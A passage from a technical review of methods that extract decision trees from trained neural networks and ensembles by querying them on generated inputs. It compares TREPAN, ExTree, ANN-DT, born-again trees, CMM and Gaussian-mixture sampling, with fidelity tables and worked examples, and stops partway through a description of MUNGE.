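On the promoter data, the marginals may be close to uniform. The four DNA letters are about equally common in *E. coli*, the bacterium the sequences come from, so the two methods would produce similar inputs. This would explain why uniform sampling didn't do much harm there, but Craven doesn't discuss it.

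Craven offers two possible reasons why local models made no difference. Either they didn't estimate the distribution better than one set of marginals for the whole tree, or a better estimate doesn't help the tree. The telephone result counts against the second, because replacing the artificial inputs with real ones helped a great deal there. The local models therefore probably failed to capture the dependencies, either because TREPAN rarely adopts them at small nodes or because they miss links between untested features. Craven kept the local models because they take little computation and never made the results worse.

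Apart from the telephone figures, Craven reports the query ablations only as curves, without significance tests or error bars. The curves are averages over the cross-validation runs, and a test fold of the heart data has only about 30 patients, so small gaps between curves are weak evidence of a real difference. Craven based his conclusions on gaps he considered clear, but their exact size is unknown.

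### An independent experiment with a similar sampler

The closest independent test is in Dancey's (2008) doctoral thesis at Manchester Metropolitan University, *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*. His program, ExTree, models each feature separately, as TREPAN does, and uses the same kernel width for continuous features. But it chooses ordinary single-feature tests by gain ratio, and it adds a fixed number of artificial inputs at each node, whereas TREPAN adds only enough to reach a minimum sample size.

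Dancey ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times on each of 12 data sets. He compared C4.5 trees grown from the true classes with trees grown from the network's labels, and then added one, two or four times as many artificial inputs as there were examples in the original data set. The table gives fidelity as a percentage, and the last row is the mean of the 12 results.

| Data set | True classes | Network's labels | Plus 1× artificial | Plus 2× | Plus 4× |
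|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance scale | 77.5 | 77.4 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| Sonar | 73.4 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 75.6 | 76.5 |
| Diabetes | 83.9 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| Heart | 85.8 | 90.9 | 92.3 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Hepatitis | 87.0 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| Housing | 85.2 | 90.0 | 89.7 | 89.6 | 90.1 |
| Labour negotiations | 81.2 | 84.4 | 90.4 | 89.3 | 92.2 |
| Wine | 90.6 | 91.4 | 93.0 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
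| Grub damage | 53.1 | 77.7 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 80.6 |
| Zoo | 94.8 | 96.1 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 94.9 |
| Iris | 97.1 | 96.9 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 97.6 |
| Primary tumour | 55.9 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 71.0 |
| Average | 80.5 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 88.6 |

Using the network's labels for the existing examples raised fidelity by 5.8 percentage points on average. Adding the largest number of artificial inputs raised it by another 2.3 points, and two thirds of this further gain came from the balance scale and labour negotiations datasets. High fidelity is weak evidence that queries helped. On the heart data, a C4.5 tree trained without using the network still agreed with it on 85.8% of patients, because both were trained to predict the same diagnoses.

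Fidelity was higher than with the relabelled examples alone on nine data sets with 1× artificial inputs, on seven with 2× and on ten with 4×. The effect is usually positive but small and erratic. In Dancey's main comparison, which used 1×, the trees grown with artificial inputs also typically had about twice as many nodes. On the iris data, the number of nodes rose from eight to 22, and fidelity rose by 0.1 points. Craven's curves compare trees with equal numbers of nodes, but Dancey's averages don't show whether queries would help a tree of fixed size.

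The data sets with the largest gains fit the theory well. Labour negotiations has only 57 examples, so its trees run out of data quickly. Balance scale contains every combination of four features with five values each (5⁴ = 625). Its features are therefore independent, and a model built from marginals is almost exactly right.

Fidelity fell on the sonar and zoo data no matter how many artificial inputs ExTree added. Dancey thought that dependencies between features probably caused this. In the zoo data, for instance, drawing each feature independently can produce an animal that has feathers and gives milk. The artificial inputs could make a tree more faithful over the whole input space but less faithful in the small part where real examples lie. The same might have happened with the telephone data, but neither Craven nor Dancey compared fidelity on the artificial inputs with fidelity on real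 ones.

Dancey's experiments with the Monk's problems, a set of artificial classification tasks about robots, isolate the effect of the queries more clearly. There are only 432 possible robots, and the test set contains them all. On the first two problems, the network classified every robot correctly, so relabelling the training examples with its predictions changed nothing. C4.5 trees matched the network on 76% of robots in the first problem and 65% in the second, while ExTree matched it on every robot in both problems.

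This is strong evidence that queries can reveal what a small training set leaves out, but the conditions were ideal. The features are independent, and on the first problem ExTree drew 500 artificial robots at each node, which is more than the number of distinct robots possible. It could therefore query the network on nearly every possible input.

### Other experiments that use TREPAN

Several other researchers have compared TREPAN with different programs or changed how it generates inputs, but their studies don't isolate the effect of its queries. Milaré, Carvalho and Monard (2002), in *Extracting knowledge from artificial neural networks*, compared TREPAN with symbolic learning algorithms. As in Craven's comparison with C4.5, the programs differ in much more than the queries.

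Krawiec, Słowiński and Szcześniak (1998), in *Pedagogical Method for Extraction of Symbolic Knowledge*, changed how TREPAN generates artificial examples and compared the result with the original on standard benchmarks. That comparison can show which generator is better, but even the better one might do worse than no queries, as the telephone data show. Faifer, Janikow and Krawiec, in *Extracting fuzzy symbolic representation from artificial neural networks*, added further heuristics for generating data but also switched to fuzzy trees, in which an input can partly satisfy a test, so any difference from the original TREPAN could come from either change.

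A program called TREPAN may make few synthetic queries, or none. In *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021), the minimum sample for choosing a split was 30, so a node with 30 or more real examples needed no synthetic ones. The average fidelity was about 92%, but much of that could have come from the relabelled training data. The "TREPAN" baseline in *NN2Rules* (2022) used only the network's training data with the network's labels. It is therefore closer to Craven's ablated version than to the full algorithm, and its results don't show whether synthetic inputs help.

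As of 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent comparison of the original TREPAN with and without synthetic queries, though one may exist. Craven's ablations remain the only direct test of TREPAN's queries on held-out data.

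## ANN-DT and other extractors that generate their own inputs

Craven attributed TREPAN's poor result on the telephone data to artificial inputs that ignored the links between features. One remedy is to keep every artificial input close to a real one, as Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws (1999) did in *ANN-DT*. Their algorithm grows binary trees. It also works for networks that output a number instead of a class, which they presented as an advance over existing techniques.

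### Sampling near the training data

ANN-DT labels inputs that it interpolates from the training examples. According to Dancey, each new input has to be near an existing example, measured by straight-line distance or by Gower's distance, which handles a mix of continuous and discrete features. Gower's distance averages the differences on each feature. For a continuous feature, the difference is the gap between the two values divided by the feature's range. For a discrete feature, it is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. If ages in the data span 80 years, a man of 40 and a woman of 50 differ by 0.125 on age and 1 on sex, so their distance on these two features is about 0.56.

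A program can draw inputs within a chosen distance of the data by picking a training example at random and moving it by a small random step. It could instead draw inputs uniformly and reject those that are too far from every training example, but this becomes impractically slow as the number of features grows. With ten continuous features scaled from 0 to 1, 245 patients and a maximum straight-line distance of 0.15, at most one draw in about 280,000 would be accepted. Moving training examples also puts more queries where real examples are dense, whereas rejection sampling covers the whole neighbourhood of the data evenly.

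Because each query starts from a complete example, links between continuous features largely survive. Links between discrete features are harder to preserve, because an input can be close to a real one and still be impossible. In the earlier example of ten true-or-false features that are always equal, changing one feature moves an input by a Gower distance of 0.1. A maximum distance below 0.1 therefore allows only copies of real inputs, while a maximum of 0.15 allows one change, which gives 20 impossible inputs alongside the two possible ones. Similarly, if "retired" were one of the heart data's 13 features, wrongly recording a child as retired would move the input by only 0.08.

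### Splitting on a continuous output

Information gain needs classes, so ANN-DT uses the variance of the network's outputs instead, as CART does for numerical predictions. If a test divides the inputs S into S₁ and S₂, the weighted variance after the split is

V = (|S₁|/|S|) Var(S₁) + (|S₂|/|S|) Var(S₂)

Suppose the network's outputs for eight inputs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. A test that separates the four low outputs from the four high ones reduces the weighted variance from 0.125 to 0.0025, or by 98%. The same formula works for two classes coded as 0 and 1. The variance is then p(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs in class 1, so it is zero for a pure node and highest for an even mix.

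Each leaf predicts the mean output of the examples that reach it, so the tree approximates a smooth function with steps. If the output rises linearly with one feature, and the inputs are spread evenly, four equal steps capture all but 1/16 of the variance. If it rises equally with five independent features, a regular grid with the same precision needs four steps on each feature, or 4⁵ = 1,024 leaves, so a tree for a continuous output can become very large even when the network computes a simple function.

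The program can also use variance to decide when to stop splitting a node, for example when the variance of the outputs there falls below 1% of the variance at the root. Unlike a test of whether all the labels agree, this rule doesn't require identical outputs, which are rare when the network returns a number.

### Splitting on how much the output varies

Dancey distinguishes two versions of the algorithm. ANN-DT(e) chooses both the feature and the threshold by weighted variance. ANN-DT(s) first chooses the feature by a "significance analysis" of the network and uses weighted variance only to place the threshold.

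The significance analysis measures how much the network's output changes along the straight line between two sampled inputs, xᵢ and xⱼ. In the notation of *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), with two apparent misprints corrected, this is

vᵢⱼ(f) = ∫ |∇f(x) · u| dx, from xᵢ to xⱼ

Here f is the network's output, ∇f is its gradient (the rate of change in each feature) and u is a step of length one along the line. The survey prints xᵢ as both limits of the integral, which would make every value zero. Because the integral uses the absolute value of the product, rises and falls add up instead of cancelling. ANN-DT(s) then calculates how strongly this variation correlates with the distance between the two inputs on each feature, and splits on the feature with the highest correlation.

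A program can approximate all of this with queries alone:

1. Pick two sampled inputs that reach the node.
2. Submit a series of evenly spaced inputs on the line between them.
3. Add up the absolute changes in the network's output from each input to the next.
4. Repeat for many pairs, and correlate the totals with the pairs' distances on each feature.

The following invented network shows why the two versions can disagree. It predicts a crop's yield from temperature a and fertiliser b, both spread evenly between 0 and 1:

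f(a, b) = 1 − |2a − 1| + 0.7b

The yield rises with temperature up to the midpoint and then falls. Temperature accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the output, but both halves of its range have the same average yield, so a split in the middle removes no variance. The best available threshold, at about 0.19, removes 0.023 of the total variance of 0.124, while splitting fertiliser at 0.5 removes 0.031. ANN-DT(e) would therefore split on fertiliser first. Across the full temperature range, the output changes by a total of 2 (up by 1 and down by 1), compared with 0.7 for fertiliser, so ANN-DT(s) would split on temperature. A significance analysis should help in cases like this, and Schmitz and colleagues report significant benefits over weighted variance "in certain cases".

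The analysis has two drawbacks. First, it can take many queries. A sample of 1,000 inputs forms 499,500 pairs, so querying 20 points on the line between each pair would take about ten million queries at a single node. Randomly selecting 5,000 pairs would reduce this to 100,000. Second, the choice of feature can depend on how the network behaves where there are no data, even if every sampled input is close to the data, because a line between two clusters of real examples passes through empty space.

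### How faithful ANN-DT's trees were

Schmitz and colleagues report that ANN-DT compared favourably with CART in three case studies. Dancey gives figures for one of their data sets, in which the target is

y = sin(4πθ − φ) + 0.3x + 0.2ε

The features θ and x lie between 0 and 1, φ takes one of two values that shift the wave, and ε is noise with a standard deviation of 1. A fourth feature, s, has no effect. The training set had 300 noisy examples, and the test set had 1,200 examples without noise. The task is hard because a tree needs several splits on both θ and φ before the error falls much.

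The table gives the results in per cent. Dancey captions them as errors, but he labels the accuracy row R² (the share of variance that a model explains), and higher values are better in both columns. CART and M5 learned from the original data. M5 and ExMT(b), Dancey's own method for extracting trees from networks, put a linear equation in each leaf.

| Model | Match with the true function | Match with the network |
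|---|---|---|
| Network | 86.1 | – |
| CART | 32.9 | 27.5 |
| M5 | 61 | 56 |
| ANN-DT(e) | 77.6 | 84 |
| ANN-DT(s) | 82.3 | 87.2 |
| ExMT(b) | 92 | 88 |

The advantage of ANN-DT(s) over ANN-DT(e) is consistent with the crop example, since this output also rises and falls. Comparing ANN-DT(e) with CART is a better test of the artificial inputs, because both methods use weighted variance and predict a constant at each leaf. ANN-DT(e) matched the network far better than CART did, but it had the network's labels as well as extra inputs. The labels alone probably don't explain the whole gap, because noise makes up only about 7% of the variance in the training targets, so replacing the targets with the network's smoother outputs removes little variance. The extra inputs probably helped a good deal, although differences in tree size or pruning could also have contributed.

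Neither Dancey's comparison nor the summary of results by Schmitz and colleagues includes a test of ANN-DT trees grown from the 300 relabelled examples alone, which would have settled this. Dancey also doesn't say whether he ran ANN-DT himself or copied its figures from the original paper. If he copied them, the trees in the table imitate different networks, and the gap of 0.8 points between ANN-DT(s) and ExMT(b) means very little.

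### ExTree keeps the sampler and changes the tree

ExTree, the program behind the 12-data-set comparison in the previous section, uses TREPAN's sampling with ordinary single-feature tests. A discrete feature gets one branch per value. The two programs also treat the inputs at each node differently:

| | TREPAN (thesis version) | ExTree |
|---|---|---|
| New estimate of the features' distributions | Only if a significance test finds a change | At every node |
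| Artificial inputs after a split | Discarded and replaced | Passed down to the children, with new ones added |
| Thresholds for continuous features | Midpoints between real examples | Midpoints between real or artificial examples |
| Final pruning | Real validation examples | Can use artificial validation examples |

ExTree re-estimates the distributions at every node, so it detects dependencies sooner than TREPAN. If all eight patients at a node are male, ExTree generates only male patients there, whereas TREPAN still generates as many women as men in the earlier example. The drawback is that ExTree will never generate a woman at that node, even if women could reach it.

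Passing the artificial inputs down to the child nodes saves queries but makes those nodes look purer than they are. TREPAN avoids this problem by drawing new inputs for each node.

ExTree's thresholds are a clear improvement. Dancey gives an example in which the best threshold is 0.5 but the nearest real examples are at 0.4 and 0.8, so the midpoint is 0.6. Artificial inputs at 0.45 and 0.6 move the midpoint to 0.525. He tested this kind of refinement on a two-feature problem in which points below a sine curve belong to one class and points above it belong to the other. The network, trained on 100 random points, classified 97% of the test points correctly.

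| Artificial inputs | Fidelity | Accuracy | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 87% | 9 |
| 100 | 89% | 88% | 13 |
| 200 | 94% | 93% | 21 |

The ten-point gain in fidelity is large, but it came with a tree more than twice the size. The problem also suits the sampler because its two coordinates are independent, as the inputs are in the Monk's problems.

On real data, changing the type of leaf raised fidelity more than adding queries did. Dancey's ExLMT works like ExTree but puts a logistic model in each leaf, a formula that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability for each class. With one artificial input per real example, average fidelity over the 12 data sets was 87.6% for ExTree and 93.3% for ExLMT, and the average number of nodes fell from 61 to 11. Quadrupling the artificial inputs raised ExTree's fidelity by only one point. However, a person reading an ExLMT tree has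 to read an equation at the end of each path.

On a data set about how many hours different mammals sleep, one version of ExMT produced "trees" with a single node, containing one linear equation and no tests. Their predictions differed from the network's by only 0.31 hours (root mean square), compared with 1.23 hours for M5 trees that learned from the original data. Presumably the network was close to linear, so a larger tree would have added little.

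### Searching for prototypes

*Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks* (Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya, 1999) uses a genetic algorithm, rather than an estimated distribution, to generate inputs to the network. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate inputs, combines and randomly alters the better ones, and repeats this over many generations. The search yields a set of prototypes, a second step selects some of them, and a standard program such as ID3 or C5.0 grows a tree from the selection.

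The result depends on what counts as a "better" input. An obvious choice is to favour inputs that produce a high network output for a given class. The search then finds inputs that the network classifies confidently. These are useful as typical examples of each class, but they may be far from the boundary between classes, where the tree needs the most detail. They may also be far from any real input, because the score does not use the data.

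Prototypes also may not occur in realistic proportions. Suppose a network returns "yes" for 5% of real inputs, all in a region that also contains 10% of real inputs, which the network classes as "no". The best single label for the region is "no", which is wrong for 5% of real inputs. If the tree learns from equal numbers of "yes" and "no" prototypes, "yes" will be far more common in that region, so the tree will label it "yes", which is wrong for 10% of real inputs. Weighting the prototypes could correct this, but that requires estimating how common each kind of input is, which brings back the problem of modelling the data.

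Krishnan and colleagues report that their method can extract several highly accurate and comprehensible trees from one network. That helps a user who wants to choose the most readable tree, but high accuracy doesn't show that the prototypes made the tree more faithful to the network than relabelled training examples would have.

### DecText and Trepan Reloaded

Olcay Boz introduced DecText in 2002 in a paper that is easy to confuse with Krishnan and colleagues' because it has the same title. His main change was to grow ordinary trees like those of C4.5, without m-of-n tests, which he thought suited only m-of-n problems and could make trees for other problems very complex. DecText offers four ways of choosing a split, which Pratesi and Guidotti, in *Single Tree Approximation*, describe as attempts to find the most relevant features and keep the tree compact. Boz also introduced new methods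 for dividing continuous features into ranges and for pruning.

Boz reported high fidelity for DecText, but DecText changes so much of the tree-growing procedure that we can't tell from its overall fidelity how much the artificial inputs contributed. Its splitting methods could be combined with any of the generators described here.

*Trepan Reloaded* (2020), by Roberto Confalonieri and colleagues, likewise grew a tree by querying a network, as TREPAN does. It added an ontology, a structured description of how the concepts in a field relate, and changed the information gain to favor features linked to more general concepts. In a user study with examples from finance and medicine, people found the resulting trees easier to understand than standard TREPAN trees. This supports the changed splitting rule, not any particular way of generating inputs.

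### Methods devised for ensembles

Like networks, large ensembles of trees or rules are hard to read, even if each member is readable by itself. Leo Breiman and Nong Shang's *Born Again Trees* (1996) addresses this by training a single tree on artificial examples that the ensemble has labelled. To make an artificial example, the method starts with a real one and goes through its features. With a set probability, it replaces each value with the value from another randomly chosen example.

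The replacement probability controls how much of the original structure is kept. At 0%, the method only copies examples, and at 100%, every feature is independent, as in TREPAN's model at the root. For the ten features that are always equal and are each true half the time, a replacement probability of 25% gives each feature a 12.5% chance of changing, because half the replacements have the same value as before. About 26% of the artificial examples (0.875¹⁰) are then possible inputs, compared with 0.2% under independent sampling. Most are still impossible, but the method is very easy to program because it needs no kernel widths, distances or density estimates.

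Pedro Domingos's Combined Multiple Models, or CMM (1997), trains an ensemble of rule sets on different random samples of the data, generates new examples from the regions described by their rules, and labels these by the ensemble's vote. The original learning program then produces a single rule set from the new and old examples together. On 26 data sets, the result kept an average of 60% of the ensemble's accuracy gain over a rule set learned from the original data alone, but it was typically two to six times as complex as that rule set. Domingos also varied the number of generated examples and found a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. This is better evidence of the examples' effect than a single comparison would be, though it concerns accuracy rather than fidelity.

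These generators work with ensembles of any kind of model, except that CMM needs models with regions it can sample from. Extractors designed for single networks also work on ensembles, as TREPAN did on the telephone data. Dancey applied ExTree to groups of ten networks and obtained an average fidelity of 86.1%, only 1.5 points lower than for single networks. Most of the difference came from one data set, on insect damage to pastures.

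### The same data with different generators

A small invented data set shows how the generators differ. It has 600 patients and two features, age (x₁) and blood pressure (x₂), both scaled from 0 to 1. There are 100 patients at each of six points: (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2), (0.3, 0.3), (0.7, 0.7), (0.8, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.9). Young patients always have low blood pressure and old patients always have high blood pressure.

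The table shows which of four new inputs each method could generate. The entries are based on a maximum straight-line distance of 0.15 for ANN-DT and on CMM rules that test only whether x₁ is above 0.5, so x₂ can take any value.

| Generator | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN or ExTree, at the root | Yes | Yes | Almost never | Yes |
| ANN-DT | Yes | Yes | No | No |
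| Born-again trees | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| CMM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Born-again trees can't produce (0.25, 0.25) because they only reuse observed values. TREPAN's kernels fill the small gaps between neighbouring values, but with 600 patients they are only 0.04 wide, so they almost never reach the middle of the range. Both methods can produce a young patient with high blood pressure. At TREPAN's root, half of the artificial patients combine the age of one group with the blood pressure of the other. For born-again trees with a replacement probability of 25%, the share is 22%. TREPAN and ExTree stop producing such patients after a split on age at 0.5, because the change in blood pressure is more than large enough to give each branch its own model.

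A genetic search could reach any of the four inputs but may not keep them. If the network's output for "yes" rises with x₁ + x₂, a search for the inputs it classifies most confidently moves towards (0, 0) for "no" and (1, 1) for "yes". A tree program that splits halfway between these prototypes puts its threshold at 0.5. This threshold works if the network's answer changes in the gap between the two groups. But if the answer changes at x₁ + x₂ = 0.5, the tree disagrees with the network on all 100 patients at (0.3, 0.3), and its fidelity is 83%.

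The unrealistic patients can also make a tree larger. Suppose the network returns "yes" when x₁ + x₂ is above 0.95. A tree that only tests whether x₁ is above 0.5 agrees with the network on all 600 real patients, but on only 89% of the artificial patients that born-again trees would use. A program that judged the tree on those artificial patients would keep adding tests that aren't needed to match the network on the real ones. The extra tests would help only if the hospital began to admit young patients with high blood pressure. If those patients' values were spread evenly over the same levels, the one-test tree would disagree with the network on two thirds of them.

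## Sampling from joint input models

In the previous example, half of the artificial patients at TREPAN's root had an unrealistic combination of age and blood pressure. A joint model can learn which combinations are rare. To grow a tree with such a model, a program has to fit it to a small dataset and then use the model to generate inputs that reach a particular node.

### Bayesian networks

Craven suggested a joint model himself, as future work. Because TREPAN's marginals missed known dependencies in the telephone data, he proposed using a Bayesian network as the instance model. Despite the name, this is not a neural network. It arranges the features in an order, gives each feature a few "parents" among the earlier ones, and stores a table of the feature's probabilities for each combination of the parents' values. The probability of a complete input is the product

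P(x₁, …, x_k) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

In the hospital where 20% of patients are children and 30% are retired adults, the model can make childhood the parent of retirement. The table gives children a 0% chance of being retired and adults a 37.5% chance (0.3/0.8). A program that draws a value for childhood and then one for retirement never produces a retired child. The model can also represent the relationship that TREPAN's local models missed, in which c is true exactly when one of a and b is true, by making both a and b parents of c.

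Drawing the features in order works at the root but not further down, because a test on a later feature also gives information about earlier ones. If the path requires patients who are not retired, children make up 0.2/0.7 = 28.6% of them. A program that made each patient a child with the usual probability of 20% and then set retirement to "no" would produce too few children. Craven therefore noted that TREPAN would need an inference algorithm for Bayesian networks to sample correctly.

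If each feature depends only on the one before it, the counting table from the earlier discussion of exact sampling can be extended to do this. Let q(i, j, v) be the probability that exactly i of an m-of-n test's conditions hold among features j onwards, given that feature j − 1 has the value v. The program fills in the table from the last feature backwards, using

q(i, j, v) = Σ P(xⱼ = w | xⱼ₋₁ = v) q(i − cⱼ(w), j + 1, w), summed over the values w

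Here cⱼ(w) is the number of the test's conditions that the value w satisfies. To apply a single-feature test, the program omits forbidden values from the sum. It then picks the number of conditions that will hold, in proportion to the probabilities in the table. Next, it draws the features in order, weighting each value by its term in the sum. Each further m-of-n test on the path needs its own count. For densely linked Bayesian networks, exact inference can take exponential time.

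Rejection sampling works for any joint model. The program draws complete inputs and sorts them down the tree. If 32 leaves are equally likely, 320,000 draws give each leaf about 10,000 inputs. But a leaf that receives 0.1% of inputs needs about ten million draws to collect the same number.

A Bayesian network also needs enough data to estimate the probabilities in its tables. If a feature has two parents with four values each, 245 patients leave an average of about 15 for each of the 16 combinations of parent values. With a third such parent, the average falls to about four.

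### A mixture of Gaussians

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, chose a joint model that makes it easy to sample at any node. Their model is a mixture of K clusters, each with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution for every feature. The features are independent within a cluster but can depend on each other overall. If cluster j has weight φⱼ, and feature i has mean μⱼᵢ and standard deviation σⱼᵢ there, the density is

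p(x) = Σⱼ φⱼ Πᵢ N(xᵢ; μⱼᵢ, σⱼᵢ)

The standard fitting method, expectation-maximisation, alternates between calculating how likely each cluster is to have produced each training example and using those probabilities to re-estimate the weights, means and standard deviations.

For the 600 patients in the previous example, two clusters capture the main dependency. One is centred on (0.2, 0.2) and the other on (0.8, 0.8), with standard deviations of about 0.08, so the model almost never produces a young patient with high blood pressure. It does produce patients near (0.1, 0.3), where the data has none, because age and blood pressure are independent within each cluster. More clusters could follow the data more closely, but each adds a mean and a standard deviation to estimate for every feature.

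The tree uses ordinary tests such as x₁ ≤ 0.5 and grows as follows:

1. Start with a single leaf, labelled with the commonest class under the mixture.
2. For each leaf, draw n inputs that reach it, have the oracle label them, and find the test with the highest gain.
3. Split the leaf whose test has the highest gain, judged on n additional inputs.
4. Repeat until the tree reaches its size limit or the highest gain is zero.

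The gain is the drop in Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p_y², where p_y is the share of class y at the node. Gini impurity is the chance that two random inputs at the node have different classes, and each node's impurity is weighted by its reach. A leaf's priority is therefore the improvement from its best test, whereas TREPAN ranks nodes by the largest improvement that any test could bring. The program doesn't use the real examples after fitting the mixture, so its thresholds can fall anywhere.

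### Drawing inputs inside a box

A path of threshold tests confines each feature to a range sᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ tᵢ, with infinite limits where the path has no test. Together these ranges form a box. Since the features are independent within a cluster, the probability that a cluster produces an input inside the box is a simple product. The cluster's weight inside the box is

φ̃ⱼ = (φⱼ/Z) Πᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)]

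Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Z makes the new weights add up to one. The program picks a cluster using these weights and then draws each feature from that cluster's Gaussian, cut off at the limits of the box. The paper defines σ as a variance, but the formula needs the standard deviation.

Suppose a mixture has a younger cluster with a mean age of 40 and mean cholesterol of 200, and an older cluster with means of 65 and 245. Both clusters have standard deviations of 10 for age and 30 for cholesterol. The path requires an age above 50 and cholesterol of at most 230.

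| | Younger cluster | Older cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability of age above 50 | 0.159 | 0.933 |
| Probability of cholesterol at most 230 | 0.841 | 0.309 |
| Product of the three | 0.080 | 0.115 |
| Weight inside the box | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The products add up to Z = 0.195, which is also the node's reach, so the program estimates the reach without drawing any inputs. If it kept the original weights, 60% of the artificial patients would come from the younger cluster, when only 41% should.

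To draw a value from a cut-off Gaussian, the program can pick a random number u between the values of Φ at the two limits and return μ + σΦ⁻¹(u). For cholesterol in the older cluster, u lies between 0 and 0.309. If u is 0.154, the result is 245 − 1.02 × 30, or about 214.

A mixture would still work with TREPAN's trees, even though an m-of-n test doesn't define a box. If the conditions concern different features, they are independent within each cluster, so the program can use the exact sampler for independent conditions there. It only has to multiply each cluster's weight by the probability that an input from that cluster passes the test.

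### What the convergence theorem covers

Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough queries, the extracted tree T approaches what they call the exact greedy tree, T*. This is the tree that the same procedure would grow from unlimited inputs drawn from the fitted distribution P. For any positive ε and δ, there is a sample size n for which

Pr(T(x) = T*(x)) ≥ 1 − ε, for x drawn from P

with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that P has a continuous, bounded density that is zero outside some bounded region. A Gaussian mixture meets this condition if the program cuts off its tails. The best test at each node and the best label at each new leaf must also be unique. For simplicity, the proof considers only complete trees of a fixed depth.

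The proof works down from the root. If T and T* send similar distributions of inputs to a node, the gains at each possible threshold are also similar. Because the best threshold is unique, the two trees must then choose nearly the same one. Let M be the parent of node N, let t and t* be the two trees' thresholds at M, and let p_max be the highest density. With a single feature, the difference between the distributions that reach N satisfies

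‖p_N − p_N*‖ ≤ ‖p_M − p_M*‖ + |t − t*| p_max

Both terms on the right shrink as n grows, so the trees also agree at the next level.

The theorem doesn't give a useful sample size. One step of the proof bounds the error in certain estimated shares by 4 log n/√n. At n = 1,000, which Bastani and colleagues used for their diabetes experiment, the bound is 0.87, which is nearly useless for a share between 0 and 1. Even with a million inputs it is 0.055. Actual sampling errors are much smaller, but a user can't work out from the theorem how faithful a particular tree is.

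T* may also be a poor copy of the oracle. If it agrees with the oracle on 70% of inputs from P, more queries will only bring the extracted tree's fidelity closer to 70%.

A more serious limitation is that P is only an estimate of the real distribution. In a companion paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) say that their method avoids overfitting because the sampling error goes to zero. This is true of the error from drawing a finite number of inputs from P, but if the mixture is wrong, the resulting error remains however many queries the program makes.

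For example, suppose someone fits a single Gaussian cluster to the 600 patients, which makes age (x₁) and blood pressure (x₂) independent, each with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The network returns "yes" when x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ > 0.25. The network gives "yes" to 79% of the artificial young patients, so a tree with a single test on age labels all young patients "yes". Among the 300 real young patients, only the 100 at (0.3, 0.3) get a "yes" from the network. The tree's fidelity on real patients is therefore 67%, however many queries the program makes, while a single leaf labelled "no" would reach 83%.

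With two clusters, the network classifies only 27% of the artificial young patients as "yes", so the tree labels them "no" and also reaches 83%. Adding a test on blood pressure would make the tree perfect on the real patients with either mixture, so the better input model matters here only because the tree is so small.

### How faithful the mixture trees were

Bastani and colleagues first tested their method on a random forest, an ensemble of many decision trees, that predicted diabetes risk from diagnoses, prescriptions and demographic details. The data had 384 features but only 404 training patients. Many of these features are presumably yes-or-no, and a plain Gaussian would give them impossible values such as 0.4. Bastani and colleagues describe the extension to categorical features as easy. The second oracle was a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, with four features and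 200 inputs per sample.

They compared their trees with CART trees and born-again trees of the same size. Over 20 random splits of the data, their trees had higher median fidelity at every size. They measured fidelity by the F1 score, which combines the share of the tree's positive predictions that match the oracle with the share of the oracle's positives that the tree also labels positive.

In the comparison with born-again trees, both methods drew from the same Gaussian mixture, but the born-again program used rejection sampling, which left it with few new inputs deep in the tree. Its lower fidelity is therefore evidence for generating a fresh sample at each node, as TREPAN does. However, none of the baselines used TREPAN's simpler model of independent marginals, so the experiment doesn't show whether a joint model produces more faithful trees.

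The paper also compares the method with CART on other data sets. These are the F1 scores for fidelity on the classification problems:

| Data set | Examples | Oracle | Mixture sampling | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | Forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | Neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | Forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | 366 | Neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
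| Prostate cancer | 97 | Forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | Neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The average gain is 0.027. The largest gain is on the smallest data set, where extra inputs should help most, but a test set drawn from 97 patients is too small to measure that gain precisely. The new trees' squared error relative to the oracle was 8% to 38% lower than CART's on four regression problems and 66% lower on a pendulum controller.

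The diabetes tree also revealed a questionable pattern in the forest. For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted a low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor, who might have advised them on prevention. The data supported this explanation, since patients in this group with no previous visits had a higher risk than those with one. The tree could show this pattern because it describes subgroups, which a score for each feature's overall influence does not. But the forest's F1 score for predicting diabetes was only 0.24, so even a perfectly faithful tree would have predicted the disease poorly.

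### MUNGE and other sources for compressed models

Model compression also trains a simple model to imitate a complicated one, but the aim is to save computation and storage, so the simple model doesn't have to be readable. Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil's *Model Compression* (2006) compared three sources of artificial inputs for this purpose: independent marginals, a naive-Bayes estimate and an algorithm called MUNGE. Papamakarios (2015), in *Distilling Model Knowledge*, gives a second-hand account of that work, and *Model Compression and MUNGE*, a blog post with code, describes the algorithm. It works like this:

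1. Scale each continuous feature to run from 0 to 1, and make a copy of the data set.
2. For each example in the copy, find its nearest neighbour.
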